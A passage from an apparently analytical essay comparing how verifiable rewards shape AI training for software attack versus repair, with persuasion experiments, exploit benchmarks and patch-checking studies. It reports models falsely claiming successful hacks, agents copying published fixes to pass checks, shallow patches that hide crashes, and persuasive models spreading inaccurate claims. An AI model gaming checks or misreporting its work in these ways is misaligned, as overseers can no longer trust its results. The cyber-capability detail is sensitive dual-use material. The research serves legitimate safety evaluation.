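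The sceptics mostly accept that people can confirm a reported flaw, but they object that flaws may remain even when a critic reports none. They add that people would seldom notice a flaw good enough to fool them, so a shortage of known cases is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. One optimist looked at a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. This supports the claim that people can confirm reported flaws, but it doesn't show how many flaws a critic would find without help.

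Both sides can be right, because the optimists are talking about finding a single flaw and the other side about finding all of them. The optimists' point is already useful for training, since a developer can reward a model for every flaw that it reports and a test confirms. This makes finding flaws as checkable as attacking. When the model reports no flaws, that report is only as trustworthy as the model's record on programs whose flaws the developer already knew.

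### Persuasion, where neither check is simple

Logical form doesn't explain every difference between verifiers. In political persuasion, for example, neither side has to prove a claim about every case. A persuader succeeds if opinions change, and an honest adviser succeeds if each of a limited number of statements is true. Training can still favour one goal over the other.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group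 that had no persuasive conversation. They needed the control group because one person's change of rating doesn't prove that the model caused it, whereas a stolen file is enough to prove a break-in.

To check accuracy separately, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and a version of it with web search to rate each claim from 0 to 100. They counted scores above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims met that threshold. They also paid two professional fact-checkers to rate 198 messages, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's.

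Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 of the conversations to make the models more persuasive. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. The researchers also fine-tuned chatbots to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows the effects of both methods on two open Llama models and compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently after the same initial stage.

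| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Chatbot imitates persuasive conversations | +0.26 (may be chance) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. But the reward model only selected replies and did not change the chatbot's parameters, so the experiment is indirect evidence about RL. Training a chatbot directly on the same reward might affect accuracy more, because the chatbot could learn to write replies it would otherwise rarely produce. The GPT-4o comparison is harder to interpret because OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed.

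The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and method moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. In those conversations, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. False claims were probably a side effect and not the cause of the extra persuasion. When told to invent information, the larger Llama became even less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion best, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong.

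*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved listeners' opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listener ratings, the cheapest feedback a developer can collect, would therefore be almost useless as a reward for accuracy.

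The check on persuasion has a serious weakness too. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer who trained on ratings collected right after each conversation would reward a change that mostly disappears. Training for lasting change would mean waiting months for each result. Persuasion can also do good. In another of the study's experiments, AI systems raised more money for the charity Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

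In the 2025 experiments, the researchers rewarded only the predicted change of opinion, and accuracy fell. They could check each claim separately, and did so automatically, so the fall can't be explained by the fact that one example can prove an attack works while safety has to be shown in every case. A developer could add the fact-checker's rating to the reward, but would then have to watch for false claims that the fact-checker accepts.

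## Training models to find and exploit software flaws

If verifiers determine what models learn, the effect should be clear in training on software attacks. Developers have published detailed results showing large gains from training models to crash programs and take control of machines. But in the two experiments that separate the effects of RL from those of supervised training on worked examples, supervised training raised attack scores more. The verifiers also make more mistakes than the term "self-certifying" implies.

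### Turning old flaws into tasks

Many of the training tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to open-source programs and records which inputs make the programs fail. The service builds each program with a sanitizer, a set of checks that detect memory errors while the program runs. When the sanitizer finds an error, it reports the type of error and the functions that were running. Xiaomi says the OSS-Fuzz archive contains tens of thousands of manually confirmed flaws.

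For many of these flaws, a developer can recover the program from before and after the repair, along with an input that triggers the flaw. Together these make an almost complete training environment. The model receives the unrepaired program and a description of the flaw, and has to write its own input that triggers the flaw.

*CyberGym*, a benchmark with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, runs the model's input on the software from before and after each flaw was repaired. The input passes only if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Large programs can crash in many ways, but if the repair stops the crash, the input probably triggered the flaw that the repair was meant to remove.

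Such a crash is still far from a break-in. Triggering flaws is a dual-use skill, unlike turning a crash into control of the program.

### How Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi included cyber tasks in the large RL run behind its MiMo-V2.6 models, released in October 2026. The team chose flaw reproduction partly because OSS-Fuzz supplies "a volume unmatched by other security tasks". It also needed a verifier that was accurate, took little compute and gave the same result every time. This is direct evidence for one step in the argument, since a developer chose an attack task partly for its verifier.

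The team rejected CyberGym's rule because it may reject a correct input that crashes both versions when the repair is incomplete, and may accept an input that triggers the wrong flaw when the repaired version contains other changes. The team also rejected using a language model as the judge, because it gave different verdicts on the same input.

Xiaomi's verifier instead passes the model's input only if the crash it causes matches the original sanitizer report in both the type of error and the project function where the crash occurred. The task description comes from the same report, so it specifies exactly what kind of crash to produce and where. Xiaomi also gives the model a compiled copy of the program, which CyberGym withholds, so that the model can observe how the program responds to its inputs.

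Cyber tasks made up only 4% of the RL mix. Coding took 68%, visual design 13%, general tool use 12% and following long contexts 3%. Each step had 1,568 tasks, including about 63 cyber tasks with about 1,000 attempts in total.

The finished models scored far higher on attack tests than the previous-generation MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The table gives scores out of 100, including a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol where Xiaomi lists one. Flash is the smaller of the two new models.

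| Test | What the model must do | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (corrected by Xiaomi) | Trigger a described flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Xiaomi's own cyber test | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | Trigger complex flaws from bug reports | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | Advance in stages towards control | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
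| ExploitGym | Build a working exploit | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

These gains can't all be attributed to RL, because Xiaomi also gave the new models extra training on agent tasks before RL and afterwards trained them to imitate several specialised models. Xiaomi's charts show scores on MiMo Cyber Bench rising during RL, which suggests that RL contributed, but comparing model generations can't show how much.

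The scores also show that triggering flaws and exploiting them are quite different skills. Flash triggers nearly every flaw in CyberGym but builds a working exploit for only 6% of those in ExploitGym. The larger Pro model does no better on CyberGym but scores three times as high on ExploitGym. Practice at triggering flaws evidently doesn't teach a model everything an attacker needs, and the rest seems to depend a good deal on the model's size or general ability.

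A smaller experiment by the same team isolates the effect of RL. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to imitate MiMo's work, then ran RL on a separate copy of the resulting model in each of four fields. The last column shows how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score RL closed.

| Field | Verifier | Training tasks | Before RL | After RL | Share of the gap closed |
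|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Fixed rules | About 1,000 | 31.3 | 47.0 | 23% |
| Coding | Program tests | About 3,000 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 17% |
| Knowledge work | Judging against a rubric | About 1,000 | 62.2 | 70.6 | 22% |
| Web design | Visual grading | About 2,000 | 64.0 | 72.4 | 23% |

Cybersecurity gained almost twice as many points as any other field. But it started lowest, and RL closed about the same share of the gap in web design and knowledge work, where the verifiers rely on judgement. This comparison is rough because the scales differ and a model can raise its design score by learning the grader's preferences. Still, the experiment gives little sign that a stricter verifier made the attack skill easier to learn. Before RL, imitation had already raised the cyber score from 5.7 to 31.3, a larger gain than RL added.

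### Learning to take control of a computer

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a model on privilege escalation, a task closer to a real attack. The attacker already has an ordinary account on a computer and tries to gain full control of it. The team used Linux machines and placed a random secret in a file that only the administrator could read. The model succeeded if it could produce the secret.

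The researchers wanted a security agent that could run on one consumer graphics card, so that its users would not have to send sensitive data to an outside company. They started with Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and wrote generators that produced practice machines with ten types of weakness. The training had two stages:

1. In supervised training, the model imitated 2,000 successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger model. The attempts that worked best as lessons came from a teacher that had not seen the solution and wrote out its full reasoning.
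2. In RL, the model attacked practice machines itself. It received +1 for gaining control and −1 for failing, plus a bonus of up to 0.1 for speed. An invalid command cost 0.05, so every success still scored higher than every failure.

In the final test, each model attacked 12 machines ten times each. The team had kept the machines' passwords, file names and other details out of the training data, along with one entire type of weakness. An attempt counted as a success if the model gained control of the machine within 20 rounds of issuing commands and reading the results.

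| Model | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 40.8% |
| After supervised training | 79.2% |
| After RL | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no extra training | 100% |

Supervised training added 38 percentage points and RL another 14. RL mostly made the model dependable, which fits the earlier finding that RL turns occasional successes into regular ones. With only five rounds, the small model beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3% to 66.7%. The two training stages cost about $121.

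The trained model failed only on the type of weakness it had never practised, where it succeeded in two of ten attempts. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model without this training, succeeded in all ten. The gains from training therefore carried over to new machines with familiar weaknesses, but hardly to an unfamiliar type of weakness.

The model developed bad habits even with a reliable verifier. As RL continued, its success rate on unseen practice machines fell while its success rate on the training machines stayed high. The fall was largest, from 90% to 75%, when the researchers gave a bonus for using fewer rounds. The model had often begun to try familiar attacks before looking for evidence that the machine was vulnerable to them. The verifier correctly confirmed each success in training, but it could not show whether the same method would work on other machines.

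### Other uses of the same verifiers

A verifier can improve training without RL. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model attempt security tasks, kept only the attempts that passed the checks, and trained a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. The Qwen model's CyberGym score rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. The examples also covered repairs and security questions, so attack tasks may not account for the whole gain. If attack tasks do have better verifiers, they have an advantage in supervised training too.

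In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) left the attacking model unchanged and trained a second model to plan for it. They trained the planner on 260 CyberGym tasks, first with supervised examples and then with RL, and tested it on 200 others. GPT-5.5 solved 47 of these in a single short attempt. With up to eight attempts, each revised based on the previous ones, it solved 154, and with the trained planner's help it solved 169. Repeated attempts against a verifier therefore helped much more than training the planner did.

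### When the check on an attack is wrong

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 CyberGym tasks in November. A language model examined each task twice, and experts settled the cases where its two answers differed. Ding and Wu found inconsistencies in 338 tasks (22%). In 178 of these, the "repaired" version still contained part of the flaw, so a correct input could crash both versions and be marked as a failure. In another 110, the description and the repair both concerned a different flaw from the one in the original crash report. When reviewers checked a sample of 90 tasks without seeing the earlier labels, they changed two labels.

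The audit also covered one full run of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and asked whether each final input had triggered the intended flaw.

| CyberGym's verdict | Intended flaw | Another flaw, or no crash | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1,187 | 89 | 10 |
| Fail | 20 | 196 | 5 |

Counting only inputs that trigger the intended flaw lowers the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. One input that wrongly passed was for HarfBuzz, a software library that handles fonts. The intended flaw was in the code for one kind of font table, but the model's input triggered a flaw in a different part of the library. It passed because the later version of the library also fixed that flaw.

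Leaving out the unclear cases, the verifier passed 89 of 285 failures, a false-positive rate of 31%, and rejected 20 of 1,207 successes, a false-negative rate of 1.7%. Its signal, 1 − a − b, is therefore roughly 0.67, which is closer to the invented alert-triage verifier's 0.60 than to the invented break-in test's 0.98.

The verifier would probably be more accurate in training than this estimate suggests. GLM-5.3 could test its inputs on the old version before submitting them, so most of its failed attempts still caused a crash. A weaker model would more often cause no crash at all, and the verifier reliably rejects those attempts. A language model decided many of the cases, and nobody has independently validated its judgements. Most of the 89 wrong passes exposed real flaws, which would still be useful to an attacker or a maintainer who didn't mind which flaw the model found.

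Xiaomi's stricter rule should remove many of the wrong passes, but it may reject more correct inputs, because one flaw can cause different crashes. Among the 1,187 correct passes in the audit, about a third did not fully match the original report on error type and the top three functions. Xiaomi compares only the top function and tells the model where the crash must occur, so it probably rejects a smaller share of correct inputs. The trade-off looks sensible, since false negatives do less harm in training than false positives.

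David Brumley, chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, describes a related problem in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026). Programs usually contain more flaws than their examiners know about. By his account, half of the programs that experts wrote for an earlier DARPA hacking contest had unintended flaws. If a verifier rewards any crash, a model can earn full marks by finding the easiest flaw again and again, but if the task names the flaw, the model no longer has to search for it.

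Brumley's solution is to ask the model for every flaw in the program without revealing how many there are. The verifier runs each input the model submits, groups the inputs that trigger the same flaw, and adds any new flaw to the list of known ones. It then scores recall, the share of the listed flaws that the model found, and precision, the share of the model's submissions that were valid.

Suppose a program has four known flaws and a model submits five inputs. Two trigger the same known flaw, one triggers another known flaw, one reveals a new flaw, and one does nothing. The list of known flaws grows to five, and the model found three of them, so recall is 60%. Four of the five inputs worked, so precision is 80%. Brumley talks about multiplying the two, which would give a score of 0.48. But the list contains only flaws that somebody has found, so a perfect score, like a defender's "all clear",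 doesn't rule out others.

A model also learns little from pass-or-fail rewards on hard exploits, because nearly every attempt fails. ExploitBench, which Brumley helped to create, therefore divides an attack on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into 16 capabilities. Anthropic's Mythos model triggered 39 of the benchmark's 41 flaws and gained full control with 30. Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi triggered about half and gained full control with none. Rewarding the intermediate steps gives the weaker models something to learn from, but someone first has to build a check for each step.

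Models also cheat on these tasks. Brumley reports that they readily claim to have hacked a program when they haven't, so he insists on running their inputs. In Xiaomi's coding tasks, agents downloaded newer versions of a program and copied the fix. Xiaomi cleaned up the environments and had another agent search them for remaining loopholes, repeating the process until that agent found none. During the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, and attempts that the grader caught during training earned no reward. An attack task has a similar weakness if someone has already published an exploit, so Brumley's team builds environments from newly discovered flaws. He says the team supplies some companies with up to 10,000 environments a month. He has an interest in the demand for them, but the figure suggests that labs are buying environments for attack training on a large scale.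 It also shows that verifiers take expert work, even though they are supposed to come with the task.

### How good models are at attacking, and how fast they improve

The best systems tested in *CyberGym* solved about 20% of its tasks. In 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* listed four models at 83–86% and Microsoft's own system at 96%, although the 96% counts any crash as a success. The benchmark is now too easy to show much further progress.

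The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures growth in cyber capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines length as the time a human expert would need, and requires a model to succeed on tasks of that length 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks by this standard. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year.

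Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so the test could no longer measure its limit. The estimates are uncertain because they depend on few long tasks, and AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks. AISI also limited how much text each model could process, which makes the models comparable but understates what they can do.

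AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
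| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the hardest. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

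The same article cautions that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The range therefore shows that models can find a way through a fairly well-protected network, but not that they can do so while someone is trying to stop them. A separate test points to similarly rapid progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 attack challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

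Training on attack tasks may explain only part of this growth. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes AISI's view that attack skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. Xiaomi's mix, with 17 times as many coding tasks as cyber tasks, is consistent with that view, as is AISI's comparison with software engineering. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering from data by the research organisation METR, so attack skill had been growing no faster than programming skill in general. But programming also has good automatic tests, so the verifier's law would predict rapid growth in both. To test whether verifiers favour attackers, researchers need to compare this growth with progress on protective work.

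## Checking and measuring software repair

Repair allows the closest comparison with attack, because researchers can test models on either repairing or exploiting the same flaw. A verifier for repair takes more work to build than one for attack, and one built with little effort passes many bad patches. Even so, models have scored higher in several tests at repairing known flaws than at finding or exploiting flaws, and RL on repair tasks has produced large gains.

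### Two checks on every patch

A patch has to stop the attack and leave the program working. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues express this in CWE-bench as a reward:

R = S · F

S is 1 if the patched program blocks the exploits, and F is 1 if it still passes its functionality tests. Otherwise each is 0, so a patch that fails either check gets no reward.

Their example is a file server that should share only one folder. If any part of the server builds a file path from a user's request without checking it, an attacker can read files outside the folder. The defender must find and fix every such mistake, because the attacker needs only one. Switching off downloads would block every attack, but F would be 0 because the server exists to provide downloads.

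CWE-bench contains 250 tasks in eight programming languages and covers 185 types of weakness. It uses new flaws planted in real open-source projects, with exploits and tests written for each. An agent gets the code and a description of the threats the system faces, but no hint of what the flaws are, where they are or how many there are. It has an hour to find and repair them.

Such a verifier can pass a patch that blocks the known exploit but not a variation on it, or reject a sound repair because it differs from the one the team expected. To catch both errors, the team had panels of AI agents judge the patches separately. People then reviewed the cases where a panel and the verifier disagreed, and rewrote the faulty checks.

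### The price of the second check

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) built a repair test from the OSS-Fuzz archive and recorded how many flaws were left after each requirement.

| Requirement | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| A recorded change to the code clearly repaired the flaw | About 1,400 |
| The PoC triggers the flaw before that change but not after it | About 1,200 |
| An AI agent can build and run the project's own tests | About 800 |
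| An expert confirms that the tests work and cover the affected code | 615 |

The first two requirements would be enough for an attack task scored by CyberGym's original rule. The requirement for working functionality tests then removed about half of the flaws. The team kept processing new flaws and later reached 920 tasks from 139 projects, but expert review of the tests was still the slowest step.

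The second check therefore makes repair tasks scarcer and more expensive, but there are still enough for training. Even the first 615 outnumber the 374 programming problems in Plesner and colleagues' experiment.

This method covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, which sanitizers can detect. Other flaws, such as a missing permission check, cause no crash, so somebody has to write a test for each. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a system or task by hand took up to tens of hours. Setting up the software and reproducing the attack took much of that time, and an attack task would need both steps too.

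### Early comparisons of attack and defence

BountyBench used 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Organisations had paid between $10 and $30,485 to the people who reported the flaws. Agents received a description of a flaw and had up to three attempts to exploit it. In a separate task, they had up to three attempts to patch it. One flaw, in a platform for AI developers called Lunary, let users delete other organisations' projects. A successful patch added a condition to the database command so that it deleted only projects from the user's own organisation. The verifier ran the known exploit against each patched system and checked that the system still worked.

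| Agent | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Basic agent with o3 | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Basic agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60.0% |

Codex CLI and Claude Code are commercial coding products with tools for reading and editing files, while the basic agent could only type commands. With the better tools, o3's patching score rose by 55 percentage points, but its exploit score rose by only 10. Most of the defensive lead therefore seems to come from tools that companies built for ordinary programming. Safety refusals may also have lowered the exploit scores of the two Codex agents, which declined to continue in 11–14% of cases.

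In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attack and defence against live opponents in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines for 15 minutes. Each team had one Claude Sonnet 4 agent attacking the other team's machine and another defending its own, so there were 46 attackers and 46 defenders in total.

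| Result | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 28.3% |
| Attacker read a user's secret file | 13.0% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and services stayed fully available | 23.9% |
| The same, and no attacker got in | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw almost twice as often as attackers gained access. If the two rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the lead disappeared when the researchers also required the services to stay available. Defenders had often changed unrelated settings, such as those for remote login, and interrupted the services they were protecting, so they would have passed S but failed F.

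However, the stricter scoring applied only to the defenders. Gaining access is an early stage of an attack, and only six of the 46 attackers read a user's secret file. If attackers must read that file to count as successful, neither side has a clear lead. The defenders also started with the administrator's password, while the attackers had only a network address. There were too few matches for the lack of a significant difference to show that the two skills are equal. Two of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the study, and the paper urges defenders to adopt software of this kind.

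### Recent scores and their growth

CyberGym-E2E tests agents in two settings. In the first, an agent gets the PoC and the crash report and must repair the flaw. In the second, it gets only the code and must trigger a flaw itself before repairing it. The table shows two generations of models from three developers, with each model limited to $10 and 90 minutes per task.

| Older and newer model | Repairs a flaw, given the PoC | Triggers a flaw unaided | Triggers and repairs a flaw |
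|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex → GPT-5.4 | 58.5% → 87.1% | 30.2% → 67.9% | 20.7% → 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.6% → 83.0% | 29.6% → 47.4% | 22.6% → 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.3% → 84.1% | 24.9% → 39.7% | 19.2% → 37.9% |

All six models did better at repair, which counts against the simplest form of the argument, that this training has made models better attackers than defenders. GPT-5.4 repaired 97% of the flaws it had triggered.

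But the two settings give the agent very different amounts of help. An agent that receives the PoC knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it causes trouble. It can also rerun the PoC after every edit, so the check for an attack serves as half of the check for a repair. Without the PoC, the agent has to search the project for the flaw, a skill that attackers also need, and the median project has 613,000 lines. On the original CyberGym, where agents get a description of the flaw, four recent models triggered 83–86% of flaws, close to the best repair scores here. The gap in the table therefore probably reflects the difficulty of searching more than any advantage in repair.

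CWE-bench gives agents no such help. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 67.1% of the benchmark's tasks on the first attempt and 79.2% in at least one of four attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired 57.6% on the first attempt for about four cents, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Agents did worst on flaws in login systems and in how programs decide which requests to trust, where the best first-attempt scores were just under 60%. The benchmark has no matching attack score, so we can't tell from it whether agents are better at attack or repair. Collinear AI, which employs the team behind the benchmark, has a commercial interest in such tests, but the team has published 100 of the tasks with their verifiers for others to inspect.

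The argument is about how much skills improve, and on this point the CyberGym-E2E results are less favourable to defenders. Between the two generations of models, OpenAI's score rose by 38 percentage points for triggering flaws and 29 for repairing them. Google's rose by 18 and 5 points, and Anthropic's by 15 and 2. However, repair scores started much higher, so they had less room to rise. OpenAI's repair failures fell by 69% and its triggering failures by 54%. Google's fell by about the same proportion on both tasks, while Anthropic's fell by 10% for repair and 20% for triggering.

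Even these comparisons are rough. Shi and colleagues tested the older models on the first 615 tasks and the newer ones on all 920, so the difficulty may differ. Removing the spending limit also raised the share of flaws that Opus 4.6 triggered from 39.7% to 66.3%, but raised its repair score by less than two points. Newer models may therefore trigger more flaws partly because they search more cheaply.

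*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer record of when AI agents first reached various levels of skill on real software. The team used AI agents to search more than 53,000 sources, and two researchers checked every date. By about June 2025, agents could find flaws without human help, and most of their reports were correct. They reached the same level in patching four months later. They reached expert accuracy, which usually meant that about nine in ten results were correct, in August 2025 for finding flaws and in September 2026 for patching.

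Lbath and colleagues think the 13-month delay partly reflects how rarely anyone reports whether patches are correct, which makes it weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. The evidence for expert patching included an OpenAI system whose users later reversed only 0.53% of its fixes. Users are likely to reverse a patch that breaks their software, but may never notice one that leaves part of the flaw open. The difficulty of checking repairs therefore delays evidence of progress, and may or may not slow the progress itself.

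### Patches that only hide the crash

A patch can stop a proof of concept (PoC) from working without repairing the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a command has 15 or more inputs, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes left 15 inputs unpacked. Another part of mruby then treated a single value as a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

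The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed, and the proof of concept (PoC) stopped working. A similar command could still cause the same memory error through a part of the program that the agent hadn't changed. Worse, some commands that had never caused a crash still gave wrong results.

This task came from SEC-bench, a benchmark that accepts any patch that stops the PoC. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the benchmark's tasks, and 81% of its patches changed a function that was running when the program crashed. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the bug elsewhere, but the agent still changed one of those functions in 64% of them.

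To measure the problem, Shen and colleagues collected 213 flaws whose correct repair lay outside the crashing functions. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that agents couldn't simply copy a published fix. They also prepared a correct repair for each one by hand. Their full check has three parts:

1. The original PoC and automatically generated variations on it must no longer cause a memory error.
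2. On ordinary inputs, the program must cause no new memory errors and must give the same results as the correctly repaired version.
3. The program must pass the project's own tests.

The last column of the table shows how often the PoC alone would pass a bad patch, assuming the full check is always right.

| Agent | Stops the PoC | Passes the full check | Bad patches that stop the PoC |
|---|---|---|---|
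| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 93% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 95% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 38% |
| RoboDuck with GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% | 24% |

For Codex, the PoC check has a signal (1 − a − b) of only 0.07, compared with about 0.67 for CyberGym's check on attacks in Ding and Wu's audit. On these tasks, the easiest repair check to run is far worse than the easiest attack check, which is strong evidence for the verifiability asymmetry. The PoC check was also least informative for the agents that repaired the most flaws. A developer who trained a strong agent on it would reward nearly every attempt, so the agent would learn little. Part of what it did learn might be how to hide crashes.

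The result is less bleak for ordinary repairs, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws where a shallow patch was likely. Shi and colleagues found shallow patches in only "a small fraction" of the successes on CyberGym-E2E. The better check also runs automatically once somebody has written a correct repair, and generating the extra inputs takes only about 20 minutes per flaw. Defenders can therefore get a much better verifier, but each task needs expert work.

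Even a thorough automatic check can miss mistakes. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which 16–38% of the patches from two AI systems were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Lbath and colleagues cite another study, in which about 7% of 4,080 human-written security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. The two figures come from different sets of flaws, so they don't measure how much worse the AI systems were.

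Agents may also be recalling published repairs. On SEC-bench, about 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the affected code and couldn't run anything. This resemblance is weak evidence of recall, because a one-line repair can often take only a few forms, and an agent that understands the program better will more often arrive at the developers' version. On CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 found and repaired 18.8% of flaws that became public after its training data ended and 19.4% of older ones, which suggests that recall helped little there.

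### Reinforcement learning on repair tasks

The most direct evidence on whether RL can teach repair comes from Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*. They used GRPO to train Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, on 153 flaws from 59 projects, none of which appeared in the tests. The model earned a reward only when its patch passed an automatic check. The table shows its scores after 384 practice attempts.

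| Test | Flaws | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | 200 | 45.5% | 57.5% |
| CyberGym-E2E (part) | 41 | 40.2% | 53.7% |
| PatchBench (part) | 53 | 5.3% | 17.0% |

The SEC-bench score reached about 78% with 1,408 attempts, a gain of 32 percentage points. RL added 14 points in Normann and colleagues' experiment on taking control of a computer, though that model had already learned from worked examples and had less room to improve. SEC-bench accepts shallow patches, so some of the gain may not reflect real repair skill. The improvement on PatchBench suggests that the model learned more than how to hide crashes, but it amounts to only about six more flaws repaired.

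The same training did not significantly improve a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, which solved 4.8% of SEC-bench beforehand. It made no significant gain after 3,584 attempts because it almost never produced a patch that earned a reward. Rewards this rare would hold back RL on an attack task in the same way.

Lbath and colleagues got faster results without changing the models. Claude Opus 5.5 read records of failed attempts and rewrote the agent's instructions and tools. The researchers' system kept a change only if the agent then repaired more flaws in a separate set. Gemma-4-31B reached 77.7% on SEC-bench after 190 attempts, and the smaller model reached 40.8%. The larger model had often repeated one command until it ran out of time, so its new setup interrupted such loops. The smaller model tended to stop before its patch worked, so its new setup added a tool that rebuilt the program and reran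 the PoC, and instructions not to finish until the tool reported success.

During this process the researchers used a stricter check than SEC-bench's. A patch also had to withstand variations on the PoC, cause no memory leaks and handle a collection of ordinary inputs. They ran this check, which was designed to catch shallow patches, inside an automatic improvement loop.

Team Atlanta, one of the top three teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, describes RL for a narrower part of the job in *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve*. The team trained a model to choose which code a patching agent should read. The main reward depended on whether the final patch compiled, kept the program working and fixed the flaw, so both S and F contributed to training.

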